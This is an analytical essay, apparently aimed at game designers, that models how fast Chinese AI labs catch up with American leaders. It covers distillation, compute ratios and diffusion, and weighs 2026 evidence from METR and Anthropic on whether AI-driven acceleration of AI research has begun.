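Estimates of how fast the compute needed to match a known result falls vary widely. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, argues that it may fall 60-fold a year. A commenter thought the post's method exaggerated the rate and read some of its trends as 16- to 26-fold a year, but considered threefold too low. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The high ones measure the compute needed to reach a benchmark score, so they include gains from distillation and any training aimed at the test. An analysis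 of pre-training alone leaves out distillation and the later stages of training.

A designer can turn such a rate into a delay. If the leader used R times as much compute as the follower has, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the follower has to wait:

years = ln(R) / ln(f)

If the follower's compute also grows, f is the product of the two yearly factors. In the table, the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and the last column also uses the fourfold yearly growth from Gan's model.

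| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with constant compute | Wait with compute growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 26-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 6 months |

When compute grows, estimates that differ by a factor of 20 give delays of 6 to 13 months. The lowest estimate, which leaves out distillation, gives 13 months, the same as the Institute for Progress's estimate without distillation. The highest, which includes distillation, gives a delay close to the lag that researchers measure. This agreement may be a coincidence, since the inputs are rough, but it suggests that the dispute matters less for a game than one would expect from the figures of 3 and 60.

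It also warns against counting distillation twice. A game with a separate distillation rule should either set its discount for coming second near the low end, or drop the rule and use a high discount.

Individual cases are a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to match a leader falls each year. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. R1 came out four months after o1, and a tenfold fall every four months would be a thousandfold fall in a year, which even the LessWrong post doesn't propose. Reasoning probably gave followers an unusually large, one-time gain. R1's test scores, which equalled o1's, may also overstate what it achieved. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding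 tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes fast following as a Chinese national strategy for the next ten years, while China builds up its chip industry. Its guess is that China could use smuggled chips and American advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so both estimates look high so far.

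### How much of China's capability is home-grown

A government considering a slowdown needs to know how its rival's lag would change if there were less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore separates the capability China could reach alone from what it gains by following the United States. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow, so diffusion closes about half of the gap that would otherwise exist.

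A designer can't simply enter 50 percent as the diffusion share in the earlier formula, because the formula treats diffusion as part of the follower's monthly speed, and half of the gap is not the same as half of China's progress. A Chinese laboratory that learned nothing from America could still advance at the American pace, 13 months behind, if its compute grew equally fast. Diffusion would then shorten that lag without making the laboratory faster in the long run.

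ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than the 6.5 months the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation, because they also benefit from cheaper inputs, stolen secrets and news of promising techniques. If so, the lag without any diffusion would be longer than 13 months. The compute estimate of 13 months is consistent with this, because it assumes that a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has equally good methods, and many of those methods came from the leader.

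Anthropic gives a higher range. It has argued that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Stopping the evasion would widen the compute ratio, because the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. At 3.25 months for each doubling, a ratio of 50 gives a lead of about 18 months, while a 24-month lead would take a ratio of about 170. On these figures, the middle of Anthropic's range is plausible, but reaching the top would require some advantage besides compute.

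China's home-grown AI capabilities also depend partly on America. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, much of it rented in other countries. If American laboratories slowed their research, Chinese laboratories would keep this computing power unless Washington also cut off the supply, so a game needs separate moves for the two decisions.

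The Institute for Progress's figures imply that if the leader stopped entirely, Chinese laboratories would match the halted American model after about 6.5 months with the help of distillation. They could pass it after about 13 months, when their unaided research reached the same level. Both figures assume that China's compute keeps growing as before and that its models can match a model they learn from but not surpass it. The second figure is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year to catch up, if catching up means being able to go further. A game rule that used both the 6.5-month and 13-month figures would give players half a year in which the sides were level and neither was advancing.

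ChinaTalk considers two milder kinds of slowdown. In the first, American laboratories accept limits on compute or on the use of AI to automate research. This costs them part of the lead but probably not all of it, because every further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute. The size of the loss depends on how diffusion works:

| American compute advantage | Lag from compute alone | If distillation recovers half the lag | If distillation always recovers 6.5 months |
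|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The US would keep a lead under either rule if its compute were halved. If its compute were quartered, it would keep a lead only if distillation becomes less useful as the gap narrows, as in the earlier formula. That seems more likely than a constant benefit of 6.5 months. The table gives the lags once they have settled, measured at the past pace of progress, and doesn't show how long the change would take.

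In the second kind of slowdown, laboratories keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before they release it. Suppose following saves China six months, and American companies hold their models back for six months longer. Chinese laboratories then have to learn from older models, so the real gap may stay the same or even grow. But the best American model available to the public would be six months older, and the best Chinese one might appear level with it until the lack of newer American models began to slow Chinese progress. Players who see only public scores could conclude that America had lost its lead and demand an end to the tests.

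This argument depends on what the delay holds back. If staff still move between laboratories, secrets still leak and research papers are still published, Chinese laboratories lose new models to learn from but still find out which methods work. ChinaTalk also estimates that the American lead is already about two months longer than public release dates suggest, because of unreleased models.

### What Chinese laboratories contribute

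Dividing Chinese capability into home-grown and American parts obscures the Chinese contribution to American capability. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of trial-and-error training that needs less computing power. American laboratories can read about both. Graham Webster of Stanford, who wrote Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, objects to explaining good Chinese models by distillation alone and insists that there is "real innovation going on".

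More ideas probably pass from leader to follower than the other way. ChinaTalk acknowledges that Chinese methods spread to American laboratories but says American innovations far outnumber them. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to innovate faster, since they can run fewer experiments. AI Under Heaven praises Chinese work on efficiency but notes that most of it goes into products that imitate American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar criticism in 2024, warning that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality.

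Webster also questions whether one country is simply ahead. He defines a lead by the tasks a skilled user can do with one country's models and not with the other's. By that definition, China leads for users who need to run a strong model on their own machines without the developer's permission. A hospital that can't send its records to an outside company may get more from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model. In a game, such users could give a trailing player income and influence that its capability score doesn't reflect.

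An American laboratory that pauses training can still collect the methods that Chinese laboratories publish and apply them when it restarts, so its lead would shrink by less than the follower gains during the pause. This works only while Chinese laboratories keep publishing, and by April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases.

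## Whether automated AI research makes leads last longer

When AI systems do part of the research behind the next AI systems, a lead can reinforce itself, because the laboratory with the best model can use it to improve faster. Followers can benefit too, because many of them can rent, download or steal a recent model and use it in their own research. Nobody has yet observed a lead that lasted because of automated research, so any claim about which effect will be stronger is a forecast.

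### The case for lasting leads

Faster research makes each month of a lead worth more. If research runs at ten times its old speed, a leader six months ahead is ahead by what used to be five years of progress. Large technological leads can decide wars. In 1991, an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons defeated the Iraqi army in a ground war of about 100 hours. But research would have to run at 40 times its old speed to turn six months into a 20-year lead, and the leader would still have to build the weapons.

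Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that an advantage in chips can become a lasting lead in AI. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as models do more of the research.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get models comparable to that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

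The longer lead depends on stopping both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and on Chinese laboratories' use of American models as research tools. American law restricts chip sales but not remote use of the chips. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published the paper in May.

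A 50-fold advantage in compute would put the lead near the middle of that range, but Anthropic cites a much lower estimate. Under that estimate, tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which amounts to a lead of about 11 months at the earlier rate of 3.25 months per doubling. The rest of the lead would have to come from the research loop, and the paper gives no estimate of how much the loop would add.

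### The case for followers keeping up

A follower may be able to use the leader's own models for AI research. Suppose a leader builds three generations of models, each helping to build the next. A rival with access to the third can use it to build a fourth without paying to develop the first two. Anthropic includes this in its less favourable scenario, where using American models for research helps Chinese laboratories approach parity.

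AI can also shorten a lead by speeding up public research. Suppose the leader is 12 discoveries ahead and both sides gain two discoveries a month, nearly all from public research. The follower is then six months behind. If AI doubles the pace of public research, both sides gain about four a month, and the follower is only about three months behind. To stay six months ahead, the leader has to make about 12 more discoveries and keep them secret.

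Whether three months is really a smaller lead depends on how the leader wants to use it. An AI might break into a rival's computers within days, so for hacking, the 12 discoveries matter more than the months. Building factories or winning over allies takes time however good the AI is, so there the leader has lost half its advantage.

The leader can also learn from public research while keeping its own work secret, which is easier for one company than for thousands of researchers around the world. This helps the leader, but less so if its rivals become secretive too.

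### The example at double speed

The earlier catch-up equation can show how large these effects might be. Suppose the follower is again six points behind and keeping pace with the leader. AI then doubles the leader's speed from one point a month to two, while the follower's research and rate of diffusion stay the same.

With an 80 percent diffusion share, each month the follower's own research adds 0.2 points and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the gap. The gap settles at (2 − 0.2)/0.133, or 13.5 points. The leader gains two points a month, so this is a lead of 6.75 months.

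| Diffusion share at the start | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months | Lag once settled | Gap once settled | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.9 months | 11.3 months | 18 months | 36 points | 27 months |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 8.2 months | 9 months | 18 points | 17 months |
| 80% | 6.0 months | 6.6 months | 6.75 months | 13.5 points | 17 months |

With 80 percent diffusion, the lag hardly changes, but the capability gap more than doubles, and the leader could halt for 17 months instead of 12 before the follower caught up.

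The lag in months even shrinks at first. For about five months, the follower is still repeating progress that the leader made at its old speed, and the widening gap between them gives it more to copy. In the 80 percent case, the lag falls from six months to 4.8 before it starts to rise. A status card that shows the lead in months could therefore make players think the leader is losing its advantage just as it begins to pull away.

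The picture changes if AI also speeds up the follower's own research, or the rate at which it copies.

| What speeds up | Settled lag, 20% diffusion | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed doubles | 18 months | 9 months | 6.75 months |
| Leader's speed doubles, follower's own research rises by half | 12 months | 7.5 months | 6.4 months |
| Both double | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both double, and so does the rate of diffusion | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

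To double its research speed, the follower needs a good enough model and enough chips to run its AI researchers. If the model alone were enough, the follower would get the same boost when it reached that level, about five months after the leader. The lag would then return to six months, although the gap would be 12 points instead of six. But a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can't run as many copies, so for China a 50% increase in speed seems more plausible than a doubling. American rivals with plenty of chips could come much closer to doubling. Doubling the rate of diffusion looks hard for anyone while a large training run takes about three months.

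AI may also keep accelerating research instead of doubling its speed once. Suppose the leader's speed grows at a continuous rate of g a month, and the follower's own research becomes negligible by comparison. If diffusion closes a share d of the gap each month, the calendar lag approaches:

lag = ln(1 + g/d) / g

In the 80 percent case, this gives a lead of 6.2 months if the leader's speed doubles every year and 5.4 months if it doubles every six months. The gap in points grows without limit, but the lead in months does not grow.

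These results depend on the follower learning more from the leader as the gap widens. In the 80 percent case with a single doubling, diffusion eventually has to supply 1.8 points a month, up from 0.8. If the follower can't absorb more than 0.8, it continues at one point a month while the leader gains two. The lag then reaches nine months after a year, 12 after a year and a half and 15 after two years. So a lead as long as Anthropic hopes for is possible even with a lot of diffusion if followers can't copy any faster than they do now, but nobody has measured whether they can.

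### Keeping the best models in-house

A leader can stop rivals from building on its best model by using that model only for its own research and selling something weaker or narrower. In the earlier example, keeping a model private more than doubled the time rivals took to catch up.

Laboratories were already holding back their strongest models in 2026. Besides restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic had three stronger models in-house. It finished training them between July and October, and staff used them in their research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. A rival that distilled Anthropic's public models would have been learning from an older generation.

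A leader that withholds a model can also lose part of its advantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that he thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Rivals keep working while a model stays private, so its owner loses time as the only seller. In his second essay on pacing AI development, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei refers to giving up parts of Anthropic's "commercial lead". The research lead may have held up better, since an unreleased model can still help build the next one. A game could track sales and research separately, as long as lost sales leave the leader less money for chips.

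Private models are also more valuable to steal, because a thief gets a research assistant along with the model. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can verify either date.

The methods that speed up research can spread too. Anthropic let METR examine its internal research, then removed much of the evidence from the public report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the details commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive. Anthropic evidently expects that rivals could use what it has learned.

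### Whether the acceleration has begun

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

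The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, computing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

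Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter a lot to this evidence. The public models alone, thezvi acknowledges, could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

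METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Most of the AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was doing about a quarter of the research work from start to finish under supervision by August, up from almost none earlier in the year.

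Rodriguez explains that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and Ord calculates that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence Anthropic redacted. That is a fair answer to the claim that METR overlooked something, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't check. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it covers tasks that are easy to grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

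Staff put their own gains much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, instead measured code output, and found that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. He infers that researchers' output at least doubled, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree with him.

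A twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, as a rough model from Cotra shows. The model assumes that compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress. For the total to double from two to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, it has to become nine times faster, the square of three. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

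In her model, algorithms supply half of the progress before the acceleration and three-quarters afterwards. A follower can copy the leader's algorithms but not its chips, so more of the leader's progress can leak after the acceleration, though the follower still needs chips to test what it copies.

### Faster progress and longer leads

METR compares Anthropic with its own past. Lorica reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or had tuned its models less to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its acceleration is a follower closing a gap. Rivals may also have sped up, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

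Leads among public models have not clearly grown longer. The acceleration began around October 2025, but Raschka's release-day lag for open models fell between July and November 2026, and Epoch AI's average lag had grown by only a month. The lead in private models may still have grown.

A year is also too short to tell which diffusion share is right. In the doubled-speed example, the lag after 12 months is between 6.0 and 7.9 months, depending on the share. That difference is smaller than the disagreement between ways of measuring the Chinese lag. The settled lags of 6.75 and 18 months would be easy to tell apart, but the 18-month lag would take many years to develop.

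New rules could weaken the research loop before then. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, though it exempts safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. If such a law bound American laboratories but not a Chinese one whose models were four months behind, the Americans would do their research with models two or three months old, while the Chinese laboratory could use its newest at once. The American lead in the models used for research would shrink from four months to one or two, although the Americans could still run many more copies.

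Some forecasters expect the race to end before the lags settle. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris puts the chance of that at about one in three. In the doubled-speed example, a leader that finished after 12 months would be 12 to 16 points ahead. If the leader stopped there, a follower whose research had not sped up would need another 14 to 16 months to catch up, or 9 to 12 if its research speed doubled once the leader had finished.
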